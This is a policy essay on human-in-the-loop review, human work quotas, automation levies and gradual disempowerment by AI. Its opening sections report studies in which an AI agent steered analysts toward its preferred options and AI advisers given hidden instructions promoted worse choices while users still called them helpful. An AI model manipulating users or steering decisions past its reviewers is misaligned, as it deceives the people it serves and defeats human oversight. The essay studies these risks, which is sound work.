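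The coin flips had a smaller direct effect on the final recommendation, about 17 percentage points, which could have been chance. But predictions based on the agent's leanings on the four earlier choices were right for 82 per cent of the recommendations, compared with 61 per cent for always guessing the more common one. Herdağdelen and colleagues describe that analysis as exploratory, so it needs repeating. If it holds up, a reviewer who checks only the last step may be approving a result that the agent largely decided in earlier steps.

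The timing of the advice probably mattered. In 77 per cent of the decisions, according to KIberblick, the agent argued for a position before the analyst had taken one. It seldom explained why a competent analyst might prefer the alternative. In 39 per cent, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

The study used one task with invented data, the analysts were new to farming, and the researchers told the agent to favour a side. Without that instruction, the agent still favoured certain options, choosing the same five in 91 per cent of runs. If many offices used the same model, they could all adopt its preferences while each believed it had reached its own conclusion.

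It is harder to fault the analysts for following the agent, because both answers were defensible and the analysts did better work with it. According to 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, 55 per cent of the analyses done without AI had serious flaws, compared with 6 per cent of those done with it. The median time also fell from 90 minutes to 65. Someone who mainly wants correct analysis could reasonably accept the deference, but it should worry anyone who wants people to steer decisions, because most of the decisions in this study followed a coin flip.

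Deference becomes more dangerous if an AI is pursuing goals that conflict with the user's. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment in which 233 people rated options for everyday decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy, before and after consulting an AI adviser. Some advisers had a hidden instruction to promote a worse option, and they raised the odds that people would prefer it by a factor of roughly five to eight. In the financial scenarios, at least 79 per cent of people who used a misaligned adviser still called it helpful. These were private choices by people with no duty to check the advice, so trained officials might do better.

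Expertise may give some protection. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Iqbal (2026) watched 20 professionals use an AI agent on a data-science hiring test. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and checked the output, so they completed less. In the Anthropic study, however, neither research experience nor self-rated expertise reliably reduced deference. The two results are compatible because an expert can spot an invalid solution more easily than a one-sided argument for a valid one.

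### 1.2 seconds per claim

Governments required human review long before these agents existed. Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies that prescribed human oversight of government algorithms. Some prohibited solely automated decisions. Others guaranteed that officials could override the algorithm, or required "meaningful" human involvement.

Green argues that none of these approaches works reliably. An agency can escape a ban on solely automated decisions by adding a person who approves everything. Officials who may override an algorithm often accept its bad advice and reject its good advice. Calls for meaningful involvement usually rely on explanations or training, which have not consistently made people better at spotting errors. He concludes that the policies can do harm by making faulty algorithms look safe and letting agencies and suppliers avoid responsibility. He would require agencies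 to show evidence that their proposed oversight works, and to get public approval, before they adopt an algorithm.

Green's argument is mainly about whether people catch errors, but people can influence a decision without catching errors. A judge who ignores a risk score out of prejudice, for example, has plenty of influence over the sentence. Many reviewers, however, lack both accuracy and influence, partly because they have many cases and little time, as Green told the Financial Times (quoted in Ford School, 2025).

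The American health insurer Cigna is an extreme example. Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, two news organisations, obtained internal records of a Cigna system called PXDX, which compared each test or procedure with a list of approved diagnoses. When it found no match, the system marked the claim for denial, and a company doctor signed the denial. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One former Cigna doctor said signing 50 took about ten seconds.

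One doctor denied 121,000 claims in those two months. At the average speed, that is about 40 hours of work. Spending five minutes on each claim would have taken about 10,000 hours, or two months of full-time work for about 30 doctors.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had created PXDX to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and that it was "incorrect" to say the system let doctors reject claims without examining them. It added that the reviews take place after treatment, so they don't deny anyone care. The Hospitalist reports that after patients brought a class action, Cigna said it used technology to verify coding. The company did not answer detailed questions about the figures. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team built the system, told ProPublica that no doctor or nurse reviewed PXDX denials.

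Before PXDX, a nurse and then a doctor reviewed a claim before the company rejected it. That review could cost a few hundred dollars, so paying for a cheap test was often less expensive than reviewing it. The requirement for a doctor therefore protected patients partly because the doctor's time was expensive, and it protected them much less once a doctor could sign in bulk. PXDX was only a list of rules, so even very simple software can reduce a required review to a signature.

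One of the patients, Nick van Terheyden, appealed against a $350 bill for a blood test. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial, but an outside doctor who examined his medical record found that the test had been necessary, and Cigna paid. Cigna estimated internally that only 5 per cent of people would appeal against a PXDX denial.

### What newer rules require

Human review has since become the default safeguard for government AI in the United States, according to *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026). *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age?* (Khan, 2026) sorts the American laws and bills by how much they require of the person.

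| Kind of rule | Example | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Some human review | Virginia requires human involvement in critical criminal justice decisions | A glance may be enough |
| A right to override | A federal bill would let health workers overrule clinical software | Managers may discourage its use |
| Independent evidence | California's Senate Bill 947 has a person corroborate a dismissal that software recommends | The person may look only for support |
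| Tasks closed to AI | Texas bars algorithms from denying healthcare benefits | People may copy what software suggests informally |

Washington passed a law in 2026 requiring a physician to review any algorithmic decision that would deny a healthcare benefit. By itself, this requirement resembles those Cigna already faced. A doctor signed every denial there too, so the law's effect depends on how closely regulators examine what happens before the signature.

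Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design "high-risk" systems, such as those that rank job applicants or assess claims for public benefits, so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. Another article requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

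Article 14 sets a minimum number of people for one use, remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a database. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the Act allows exceptions in policing, migration, border control and asylum. Separate confirmation helps only if both people judge the images for themselves. If they start from the same machine-generated score, they may make the same mistake.

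These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026 to the uses that the Act lists as high-risk. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, and in May 2026 negotiators for the EU's Parliament and member states agreed that the duties would start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. There is therefore no record yet of how organisations respond to Article 14. The article doesn't set a minimum time per case, so an organisation could appoint a qualified overseer with full authority and still send them 10,000 cases a day.

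### Reserved leadership in Indian villages

A reserved place can be more than a formality. In 1993 India amended its constitution to reserve a third of village council seats and a third of council leadership positions for women. Very few women had led councils before then, and many people expected the new leaders to be proxies for their husbands.

Chattopadhyay and Duflo (2004) tested this in *Women as Policy Makers*, using data from 265 councils in West Bengal and Rajasthan. The reservations rotated between councils under rules that amounted to random selection, so the councils with reserved leadership were much like the others to begin with. Later differences in spending were therefore probably due to the reservation. Chattopadhyay and Duflo also measured what women and men wanted by recording the complaints and requests each group brought to the councils.

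In both West Bengal and Rajasthan, women raised drinking water as an issue more often than men did, and councils with leadership reserved for women invested more in it. In the West Bengal sample, these councils built or repaired about 24 drinking-water facilities on average, compared with 15 for councils with unreserved leadership. In Rajasthan the figures were about 7 and 5.

Roads provided a sharper test because women's priorities differed between the two states. In West Bengal, women complained about roads more than men did, and roads were in better condition where leadership was reserved for women. In Rajasthan, men complained about roads more, and roads were slightly worse where leadership was reserved for women. If the new leaders had just preferred cheap projects or been less competent, road conditions would probably not have matched women's priorities in both states.

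There was some reason to worry that the women were proxies for their husbands. They had less education and political experience than other leaders, and more of them said their husbands helped them. But spending did not follow men's priorities, as it should have if the husbands had made the decisions. Some women may have been proxies, but enough exercised power to change average spending.

In West Bengal, the head of a council had one vote among many and no veto, but she was its only full-time member, which put her in a good position to prepare the council's business, deal with officials and follow projects through. Her influence came from outside the vote, like the planning system's in the earlier example. Reserving an ordinary seat for a woman while a man stayed head might have achieved much less.

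She also had advantages that a reviewer of machine decisions usually lacks. She held office for years and could pursue a goal across many decisions, while a reviewer normally receives one case at a time. Women in her village could tell her what they needed, and she often knew from her own life how far people walked for water, whereas a claims reviewer may know only what appears on the screen. The other members could vote to remove her as head, but voters had given her the council seat. A reviewer usually works for the organisation whose decisions they review.

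The comparison is still imperfect, because the men on the council did not work thousands of times faster than she did and could not write every proposal in seconds. A human chair of a committee of AI systems would have a similar title but might depend on them for every fact and option. India's experience makes a good case for reserving powerful offices for people, but a weaker one for requiring a human signature.

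### Time, information and authority

When the law requires a person to take part in a decision, that person needs enough time to reach a different conclusion. The time needed depends on the case, but a regulator can rule out some figures, since nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds. Logs of the time spent on each decision would reveal the worst cases, although an employer could respond by telling staff to leave files open for longer.

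The person also needs information that the machine did not select. Khan reads California's Senate Bill 947 as requiring reviewers to compile their own evidence about a worker, which is more demanding than checking whether the software's reasons sound plausible. It also matters whether people form their own view before consulting the machine. Boudreaux told RAND that he writes down his ideas before he asks an AI model anything, because he expects to accept whatever it gives him. An agency could require its officials to do the same for important decisions, or have the software present the strongest argument for each option.

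The planning example shows why people need the authority to add an option or send the question back, as well as to say no. They must also be able to use these powers without being penalized. Cigna sent its doctors monthly scorecards showing how fast they had cleared PXDX cases, and a doctor who opened every file would have looked slow. An early version of another California bill, on critical infrastructure, would have banned performance targets that push workers to accept a model's recommendations, but a later version did not include the ban.

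Liability can also undermine a reviewer's authority. If an employer blames the reviewer when an override goes wrong, but blames the software when the reviewer agrees with its mistake, agreeing is the safer choice. Conversely, a reviewer may take the blame for software errors they had no real chance to prevent. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

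Boudreaux suggests watching how often people override AI recommendations. A falling rate is an ambiguous warning, because reviewers should also override a machine less as it improves. An agency could learn more by randomly changing which of two defensible options its software recommends, as the Anthropic researchers did. If the officials' decisions change with the recommendation, the software is determining the outcome.

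Human review costs money, and the cost rises with the amount of work AI does. If software prepares ten times as many cases, an employer must hire ten times as many reviewers or give each case a tenth of the time.

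## Would better rules, levies or subsidies do more than a simple minimum?

Governments can close most of the loopholes in a simple minimum, but each fix has a drawback and tends to open a new loophole. They can also tax firms' use of AI or subsidize human work without setting any minimum. These levies and subsidies can support people's incomes even when AI is very cheap, but they are much worse at keeping people in a particular role.

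### Repairs and their side effects

The usual answer to cheap filler is a minimum cost per work, such as the labour cost test that Britain added to its film quota in 1938. For a human share, the minimum would have to count only pay to people, because a firm could otherwise reach it by buying computing power. Such a minimum would exclude good work that costs little. If it is $50,000 in pay, a documentary by two people who earn $20,000 each doesn't count. The test would exclude more films made in good faith as people used AI tools to work faster, because the same film would need fewer paid hours. A firm with no use for more human work could still meet the minimum by overpaying the people it already had.

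A regulator could instead favour the kinds of work that markets neglect. Under a framework from 2010, the CRTC, Canada's broadcasting regulator, made the country's largest broadcasters spend part of their programme budgets on dramas, documentaries and award shows. It dropped the requirement in May 2026. Broadcasters had found it too rigid as audiences changed, and nobody could agree which kinds of programme were most at risk.

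A regulator can count audience instead of airtime to stop firms from hiding protected work at quiet hours. If 50,000 people hear a song at breakfast and 1,000 hear one at 3 a.m., the breakfast play earns fifty times the credit. The station then risks losing credit if listeners switch off, which it can't fully control. It also has a reason to play established stars instead of newcomers. On a streaming service, bots could supply the audience, as they already do for much of the AI music on Deezer.

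Canada has chosen a looser approach, summarised in *The CRTC Releases Three New Policy Decisions*, a bulletin from the law firm Fasken. Broadcasters and streaming services will propose their own ways of making Canadian work easy to find. The regulator, the CRTC, will assess the proposals, set conditions for each company, and first review the results after three years. This lets each service use whatever works on its own screens, but the service also knows far better than the regulator how much more it could have done.

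Nominal participants look legitimate in a firm's records, so an auditor has to check what work they do. An agency could test human reviewers by planting cases with known errors and counting how many they catch, which would expose anyone who approves everything. The agency would have to withdraw the planted cases before they hurt anyone, and reviewers might learn to recognise them. In ordinary jobs, a firm could prepare for audits by giving people busywork that generates documents.

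Audits also need either large fines or many inspectors, since a firm gains by cheating whenever it saves more than the expected fine. If a firm saves $30,000 a year by giving someone a nominal job and auditors catch 5 per cent of such cases, the fine must exceed $600,000 to deter the firm.

France's cap on repeated songs widened the range of French music on air. A human share would need a similar cap on the number of songs credited to each person, because one songwriter could otherwise put their name to hundreds of AI-written songs a month. A limit of 20 songs a year would stop that, but it would also penalise songwriters who do write more than 20, and a record company could get around it by paying more people to lend their names.

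A large platform can afford the accounts, audience data and inspections that these repairs require, but a small record label may not be able to. Exempting small firms gives large ones a reason to split up. Canada's new spending rules exempt companies with less than C$25 million in annual Canadian broadcasting revenue, but they count the revenue of the whole corporate group, so a large company can't qualify by splitting its revenue between subsidiaries.

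### Canada's 15 per cent

Those spending rules come from a CRTC decision of 21 May 2026. Online streaming services above the threshold must spend at least 15 per cent of their Canadian revenue on Canadian programming. Canadian broadcasters must spend 25 per cent; the largest previously had to spend between 30 and 45 per cent.

The CRTC applies the 15 per cent to revenue from the previous broadcast year, excluding revenue from audiobooks, podcasts, video games and user-generated content. A company that sells films and games in one subscription would therefore gain by attributing more of the price to the games.

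A third of the money, or 5 per cent of revenue, is a contribution that the CRTC had already set in 2024 and that goes to funds for production and local news. Services can spend most of the rest on making or buying Canadian programmes, on dubbing in Canada by Canadian staff, or on certain funds. Those with at least C$100 million in revenue have extra duties. For a service with C$400 million, the minimums would be:

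| Requirement | Minimum |
|---|---|
| All Canadian programming (15% of revenue) | C$60 million |
| Production and news funds (5% of revenue) | C$20 million |
| Programmes in which Canadians own most of the copyright (30% of the C$60 million) | C$18 million |
| French-language programmes (30% of the C$60 million) | C$18 million |
| New French-language programmes (half of the French-language amount) | C$9 million |
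| A fund for channels "of exceptional importance" (1.55% of revenue) | C$6.2 million |

The same dollar can count toward more than one of these. For example, a dollar spent on a new French-language drama with a Canadian majority owner counts toward four of the six.

The decision also includes rules against token compliance. A programme counts as new only if no other service has shown it in Canada, and dubbed programmes never qualify. A producer doesn't count as independent if the service and its affiliates own 30 per cent or more of it, which makes it harder for a service to meet the obligation by paying its own companies. The CRTC limits how much spending on training can count, because training could otherwise draw money away from making programmes.

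The CRTC also dropped a bonus that let broadcasters count each dollar spent on programmes by official-language minorities, such as English speakers in Quebec, as $1.25. Over five years, the share of spending that went to French-language minority programmes had risen from 2.8 to 3.6 per cent, but the English-language share had fallen from 0.4 to 0.1 per cent. It now sets a guideline of 2 per cent for large groups.

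However, the obligation covers whole budgets, not just people's pay. A producer could spend more on AI effects and less on crew, and the service would get the same credit as long as the programme still qualified as Canadian. A rule requiring a human share would have to count wages and fees instead.

The 5 per cent contribution was already required when the CRTC made this decision. The new parts are not in force yet because the CRTC still has to set conditions for each company in separate proceedings, which it may never finish. AP's *Canadian government tells regulator to back off on charging streamers like Netflix* (2026) reports that the government told it to back down in June, after the American film industry and the US ambassador had objected. The government offered C$600 million of public money instead. Legree's *Streamers refuse to make scheduled ‘Cancon’ payments under Online Streaming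 Act* (2026) reports that the streaming services then made no new payments by the 31 August deadline.

By mid-November it was unclear whether streaming companies would ever have to pay. Canada's culture minister insisted that they would but gave no date, according to Van Dyk's *Culture minister insists Canada will eventually force streaming giants to pay* (2026). The Canadian Press' *Federal government won't clarify stance on possibility of future streamer payments* (2026) reports that the prime minister's office refused to clarify its position and that the budget provided the C$600 million for one year only.

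For now, the subsidy is generous. In *Back-of-the-Napkin Cultural Policy*, a critical analysis of the plan, Geist (2026) calculates that the Canada Media Fund, which finances television, will get C$213.4 million, compared with about C$56 million from streaming services under the 2024 contribution. But Policy Options' *Weighing Ottawa’s $600-million alternative to the Netflix tax* (2026) warns that public funding could leave Canadian content dependent on political decisions.

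A levy can shrink too, if the government charges firms that are in decline. MediaPolicy.ca's *How Carney’s $600M culture budget compares to the CRTC Netflix tax* (2026) shows that Canada's older contributions, which came from conventional broadcasters, have fallen as those broadcasters have declined since 2017. A fund for human work that drew on payrolls would also shrink as AI replaced people, while one that drew on AI companies' revenue would probably grow.

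### Fixing the number or fixing the price

A required human share fixes how much people take part and lets the cost vary, while a levy on AI limits the cost and lets participation vary. The two can have the same effects until AI gets cheaper.

Suppose an industry has 1,000 tasks, and AI can do each for $60. People cost between $60 and $160 a task, spread evenly, because they are better suited to some tasks than others. If firms must give people 30 per cent of the tasks, they will choose the 300 that people do most cheaply, each of which costs $0 to $30 more than using AI. A levy of $30 on each task that AI does has the same result, since firms use people wherever the extra cost is below $30. Now suppose the price of AI falls to $10 a task.

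| | AI costs $60 a task | AI costs $10 a task |
|---|---|---|
| 30 per cent human share | People do 300 tasks, which costs firms an extra $4,500 | People do 300 tasks, which costs firms an extra $19,500 |
| $30 levy on each AI task | People do 300 tasks, and the government collects $21,000 | People do no tasks, and the government collects $30,000 |

After AI's price falls, even the best-suited person costs $50 more than AI, so firms use AI for every task and pay the levy. The government would have to raise the levy to $80 to bring back the 300 human tasks. A subsidy of $30 for each human task would fail in the same way. It would cost the government $9,000 at first and nothing after the price falls, because nobody would claim it.

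Weitzman (1973), in *Prices vs. Quantities*, a working paper that became a famous article the next year, gave economists their standard way of choosing between the two. He considered a regulator who must set a rule before learning what it will cost firms. If the cost of each extra unit rises faster than its benefit falls, fixing the price does better on average. If the benefit falls faster, fixing the quantity does better. When both change at a steady rate, the expected advantage of the price rule is

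σ²(*c* − *b*) / 2*c*²,

where *c* is how fast the cost of an extra unit rises, *b* is how fast its benefit falls, and σ² measures how uncertain costs are.

In the example, suppose society gains $30 from every human task, however many there are. Then *b* is zero and the levy is the better rule. Once AI costs $10, the human share makes firms spend $19,500 on something worth $9,000. But suppose instead that a training programme worth $50,000 needs at least 300 human tasks to keep going, and that any smaller number is worth nothing. The levy then saves $19,500 but loses the programme.

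Income is closer to the first case, since one more wage helps one more household. Skills and votes are closer to the second, because a profession needs enough people to train its successors and a committee needs a certain number of votes to decide. The right choice depends on the benefit, not on which tool governments usually use in a field. Governments often use tradable quotas in fisheries, but *Prices versus Quantities in Fisheries Models* (Jensen and Vestergaard, 2003) found that taxes were likely to work better for one type of fishery, in which costs rose more steeply than benefits.

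Weitzman's comparison matters less if the government can keep adjusting the levy. AI prices have tended to fall, so a law could schedule increases in advance, but nobody knows how large they should be, and every revision gives the firms that pay the levy another chance to lobby. A compromise is to require a human share but let firms pay a set amount for each task by which they fall short. Austria does this with its levy on employers who hire fewer disabled workers than the law requires. If the buyout were $40 per task, firms in the example would meet the share when AI cost $60 but pay the buyout when AI cost $10.

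### Taxing automation

Economists who study taxes on automation usually start from a result that Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees published in 1971. If a government can tax incomes and spending flexibly enough, it should not tax the methods firms use to produce things. Suppose AI does a task for $10 and a person does it for $90. A tax that stops the firm from switching to AI wastes $80. The government could instead let the firm switch, tax some of the gain and compensate the worker, leaving both the firm and the worker better off.

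The case for taxing automation is that governments can't precisely compensate the people it harms. Income tax depends on what people earn, not on whether a machine took their job. A tax on robots raises the wages of workers who compete with them, so it helps people whom the income tax can't target.

*Should Robots Be Taxed?* (2022), by João Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles, models an economy in which existing workers in routine jobs can't change occupation, but young people can choose one that robots threaten less. The best policy in the model is to tax robots until those existing workers retire, and then to stop.

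*Robots, Trade, and Luddism* (2023), by Arnaud Costinot and Iván Werning, finds that the tax should also be small. It calculates the tax from how much additional robots change wages at different income levels. With American estimates, the best tax is between 1 and 3.7 per cent of a robot's value. It may even fall as automation spreads and inequality grows, because it depends on the effect of additional robots, not the harm earlier ones did. A tax of that size would not save a job that AI can do for a ninth of the price.

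Both results assume that work matters only for the income and free time people end up with. A government that also valued human skill or bargaining power would want a higher tax. The case for a temporary tax depends on young people being able to take non-routine jobs instead. If AI learns those jobs too, every generation may include stranded workers. Both papers also assume a government that wants to redistribute the gains, but the theory of gradual disempowerment predicts that governments will have less reason to do so once they no longer need people.

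*Automation and Taxation* (2021) describes research arguing that American taxes favour capital over labour, which leads firms to automate some jobs where people and machines cost nearly the same. Removing that bias would keep people in those jobs at little or no cost to the economy, but it would not protect jobs where AI is far cheaper.

The form of the tax matters as much as the rate. In the model in *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), firms automate more than is good for them as a group, because each ignores the spending lost when it dismisses workers. A tax on profits doesn't help, because a firm that earns profit π and pays tax at rate *t* keeps (1 − *t*)π, which is largest at the same level of automation as π.

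A firm that replaces a $50,000 worker with $30,000 of software gains $20,000. After a 40 per cent profit tax it still gains $12,000, so it would still replace the worker. A charge of $25,000 for each automated job would turn the gain into a $5,000 loss, and the firm would keep the worker. But a tax inspector can't easily count automated jobs in a company that never employed anyone to do them. A profit tax is easier to collect and could still pay for people's incomes.

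### Tradable credits

Tradable human-share credits would fix the total amount of human work but let firms decide which of them provide it. A firm that used more people than the law required would earn credits it could sell to a firm that used fewer.

Suppose a hotel and an insurer each have 100 tasks and must give 30 of them to people. A person costs $5 more than AI per task at the hotel and $60 more at the insurer. If each meets its own share, the total extra cost is $1,950. If they can trade, the hotel can give people 60 tasks and sell the insurer credits for the additional 30, which cuts the total extra cost to $300. At $20 per credit, the insurer pays $600 instead of $1,800, and the hotel earns $600 for work that costs it an extra $150. Hsu's *Prices versus quantities* explains that pollution permits cut costs in the same way, because the firms that can reduce emissions cheaply make most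 of the reductions.

The government could also see from the credit price how expensive it had become to keep people at work. With a fixed share, that cost would stay hidden in firms' accounts. If the price rose too far, the government could sell extra credits at a set maximum price, which would work like the buyout.

But in the example, every human task is now at the hotel. If the government wanted people to keep making insurance decisions, trading has prevented that. *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities*, which extends Weitzman's analysis to this problem, finds that fixed quotas can beat tradable ones when the things they cover are not perfect substitutes. When the benefits of each are independent, trading is never the best option. The benefits of human judges and human gardeners are presumably largely independent, so a sensible scheme would allow trading only within an occupation,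 and not at all for votes or approvals.

Trading also creates two problems with the supply of credits. First, if the hotel would have used people for all 100 tasks anyway, it has 70 spare credits and the insurer needs only 30. The price then falls to almost nothing, and the insurer can automate completely without causing any extra hiring. Second, a firm that would have no reason to cheat under a fixed share could register nominal workers just to earn credits it can sell.

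### What each tool protects

Which tool to use depends on what the government wants to keep.

| Goal | Most suitable tool | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Income | A levy on AI revenue or profits, paid out to people | A later government can spend the money on something else |
| Skills | A fixed minimum of real work or training in each occupation, with audits | The cost rises as AI gets cheaper |
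| Cultural variety | Required spending on new work by people, with rules on visibility and repetition | Audiences may still ignore the work |
| Influence | A minimum number of people in the groups that make decisions, with no trading or buyout | People may follow the machine's advice |

Subsidies can serve the first three goals, but they need a government that keeps paying. Korea's film industry did well with much smaller subsidies than France's, so larger subsidies don't guarantee a stronger industry.

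The goals can also conflict. In the 1,000-task example, the levy raised the most money after people had lost all the work. A government that relied on such a levy to pay for pensions or a basic income would lose revenue whenever a firm went back to using people, so it would have a financial reason to leave the work to AI.

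## Would human shares slow disempowerment?

A required human share would slow gradual disempowerment if institutions serve people partly because they need them, if a legal minimum keeps people needed, and if that minimum survives as AI improves. There is some evidence that institutions treat people better when they need them, but it is much less clear that a law can create that kind of need or that it would last.

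### Do institutions serve people because they need them?

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025, first version) supports this claim mainly with the history of states. Governments that needed skilled workers and willing soldiers had reason to pay for schools and extend political rights. In South Korea and Taiwan, authoritarian governments invested in education, which helped turn both into democracies about two generations later. The paper's opposite example is oil states, where a government that lives on oil money needs fewer taxpayers and can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite.

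*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) overstates the case when it says most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman. Saudi Arabia even forced private firms to hire its citizens. But Saudis have no vote on who governs them. A government that doesn't need its people's taxes may therefore still look after them, perhaps because it fears unrest, while sharing very little power. Norway is an exception, but it was already a democracy when companies found oil there in the late 1960s.

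Being needed also doesn't give people a say if they can't withhold their work. Slave owners needed the people they enslaved but gave them no say, because enslaved people could not refuse to work without risking terrible punishment.

The forum essay *preconditions of gradual disempowerment* objects that models of the process assume a society that already thinks and functions well enough. If it doesn't, a human share would preserve a poor arrangement. But Kulveit and his co-authors claim only that institutions serve people fairly well. A human share could still help if institutions that stopped needing people would treat them worse.

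### Does a need created by law give people power?

Suppose a trip earns a trucking company $900 before it pays the driver. If trucks can't drive themselves, a strike stops the trip, and the drivers can in principle bargain for anything up to $900. Now suppose trucks can drive themselves at no extra cost, but the law requires a driver and fines the company $1,000 for each trip without one. If inspectors catch one such trip in five, breaking the law costs $200 a trip on average. A company that cares only about profit won't pay a driver more than $200 a trip, because it would make more money by sending the truck out alone and risking the fine.

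The drivers' bargaining power therefore depends on enforcement. They could again bargain for the full $900 if inspectors caught every offence, but would have no leverage if inspections stopped. A long strike would also pressure the government to suspend the rule, especially once shops ran short of food.

Kulveit and colleagues describe a general version of this problem, in which people who use one system to correct another can end up more dependent on the system doing the correcting. Their main example is a state that taxes AI companies and gives the money to citizens. Because the citizens no longer fund the government, they lose one source of influence over it, while the government gains influence over them. A human share would also make people more dependent on the state, because workers whose employers used to need them would now rely on ministers, inspectors and courts.

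The shift is probably smaller than it would be with a basic income. As long as the government enforces the rule, required workers can still stop production, whereas someone who lives on state payments has nothing to withhold. Required workers also have colleagues to organise with, though in a mostly automated firm they might lack the allies who gave the railway firemen their strength.

Under a quota for human-made films, someone has to decide which films qualify, which is hard to check. A government could use doubts about AI assistance to exclude a documentary that criticizes it. Kulveit and his co-authors warn that states that police culture to protect people from AI would gain power over how citizens understand the world.

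One reply is that people can keep control of the state. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a kind of company through which AI agents could act, argues that humans will keep the power to vote and to regulate AI. It concludes that the safeguards against most kinds of disempowerment will have to be political. Every remedy that needs a law depends on politics, but governments may pay less attention to voters once they stop needing them. The token tax paper argues that governments should tax AI before they lose their incentive to do so, and the same reasoning favours requiring human shares early.

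A required human share within the state has an advantage over one in trucking, because police officers and soldiers can question or refuse orders. If the law required people to staff and command armed units, a government that wanted to break that law by force would need the cooperation of the police and soldiers whose jobs it protected. They couldn't stop a government from openly repealing the law and replacing them over several years, but they would make a sudden replacement harder.

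### How long would the rule last?

Kulveit and colleagues include required human oversight among their possible remedies, but they expect limits on AI to "serve mostly as stopgaps". Such limits give up some of the value AI could produce, and the more they give up, the more firms gain by evading them. Countries that accept the limits may also fall behind those that don't, so the most powerful economies could be the ones where people have the least influence.

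We can estimate how quickly evasion becomes worthwhile, since a firm cheats when its profit gap exceeds the cost of faking. Suppose a platform earns 4 more from an AI-made song than from a human-made one, and this gap grows by 50 per cent a year. Passing off an AI song as human costs 16, including the expected fine. The platform complies until the gap reaches 16, which takes

log(16 ÷ 4) ÷ log(1.5) ≈ 3.4 years.

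If the government doubles the cost of faking to 32, compliance lasts only 1.7 years longer, because the gap doubles again in that time.

| Growth of the profit gap | Years of compliance if faking costs 16 | Years of compliance if faking costs 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% a year | 7.6 | 11.4 |
| 50% a year | 3.4 | 5.1 |
| 100% a year | 2.0 | 3.0 |

These numbers are invented, and the gap levels off if only AI's costs fall. Suppose all songs bring in the same revenue and a human-made one costs 12 to produce. The platform then saves at most 12 by using an AI song instead, even if that song costs nothing to make, so faking at a cost of 16 never pays.

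A government could also tie the fine to the gap. If inspectors catch one fake in ten and the fine is ten times what the platform gained from it, cheating doesn't pay, however large the gap is. But a platform that complies still bears the whole cost of the gap, so it has more reason every year to lobby for repeal.

The gap could keep growing if AI work also becomes more attractive to customers. *Creative destruction* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) compared computer games designed by people with games designed by AI. Participants improved simple games by instructing an AI coding agent, and an AI model instructed the same agent separately. Other people then said how much they would pay to play the results. The average was 47 cents for the AI's games and 37 cents for those of ordinary participants. Professionals from creative industries did somewhat better than the amateurs but still worse than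 the AI, although it gave only one instruction per game and couldn't test the result.

Telling buyers who had designed a game made no clear difference to their offers. They offered about 7 cents more for the AI's games than for the human-designed ones when they didn't know, and 6 cents more when they did. This is evidence against the hope that customers will sustain a human share by themselves. But buyers played each game for only about a minute and knew nothing else about its designer, so they had little chance to become fans. An AI agent had also written the code for the human-designed games, so no game was wholly human-made.

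Competition between countries works more slowly, but its effects also compound. Suppose two economies start at the same size, and one grows by 3 per cent a year under strict human shares while the other grows by 6 per cent without them. The second is a third larger after ten years and about twice as large after 25. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) adds that when governments treat AI as a source of national power, opponents can portray any slowing down to protect skills as weakness. A required human share would be easier to keep in local work, such as nursing or driving, than in insurance claims, because an insurer can have claims processed abroad.

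### What could people do with the extra time?

Even a temporary rule could be useful, but three more years would achieve little unless people used them to develop something better. Kulveit and colleagues think that limits on AI could be a step towards sturdier remedies. They suggest faster and more representative democratic processes, laws that people can understand without a machine's help, and regularly measuring how many major corporate decisions AI makes. They also admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

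*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* instead concludes from the slow pace that most of the work can wait, because people will understand the problem much better once it has begun and will have powerful AI to help them respond. This is reasonable if people can still act when they notice the problem, but much riskier if they have already lost the necessary skills and authority.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes losing influence from permanent disempowerment, in which people also have no realistic way to regain that influence. People routinely delegate decisions while keeping the ability to change the goals, the rules and who is in charge. A human share might therefore be worth having even if it gave people little influence now, as long as it preserved their ability to take decisions back.

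*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) models how institutions might lose the capacity to challenge AI's recommendations. In the model, institutions react to visible crises while neglecting slower and larger risks, a habit called "policy myopia". This leads them to hand more decisions to AI, which weakens their capacity to challenge it. That capacity falls by up to 8 per cent a year, in proportion to the share of decisions delegated, and by another 9 per cent if people don't use it.

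Under those rates, an agency that delegated everything and let its own judgement lapse would lose half its capacity in less than four years. If it delegated only half of its decisions and its staff kept practising on the rest, the same loss would take about 17 years. Sahoo proposes that people should have to deliberate over some high-impact decisions, even if AI would decide better, because the ability to deliberate fades without use. He also wants protected budgets for institutions that work on long-term risks.

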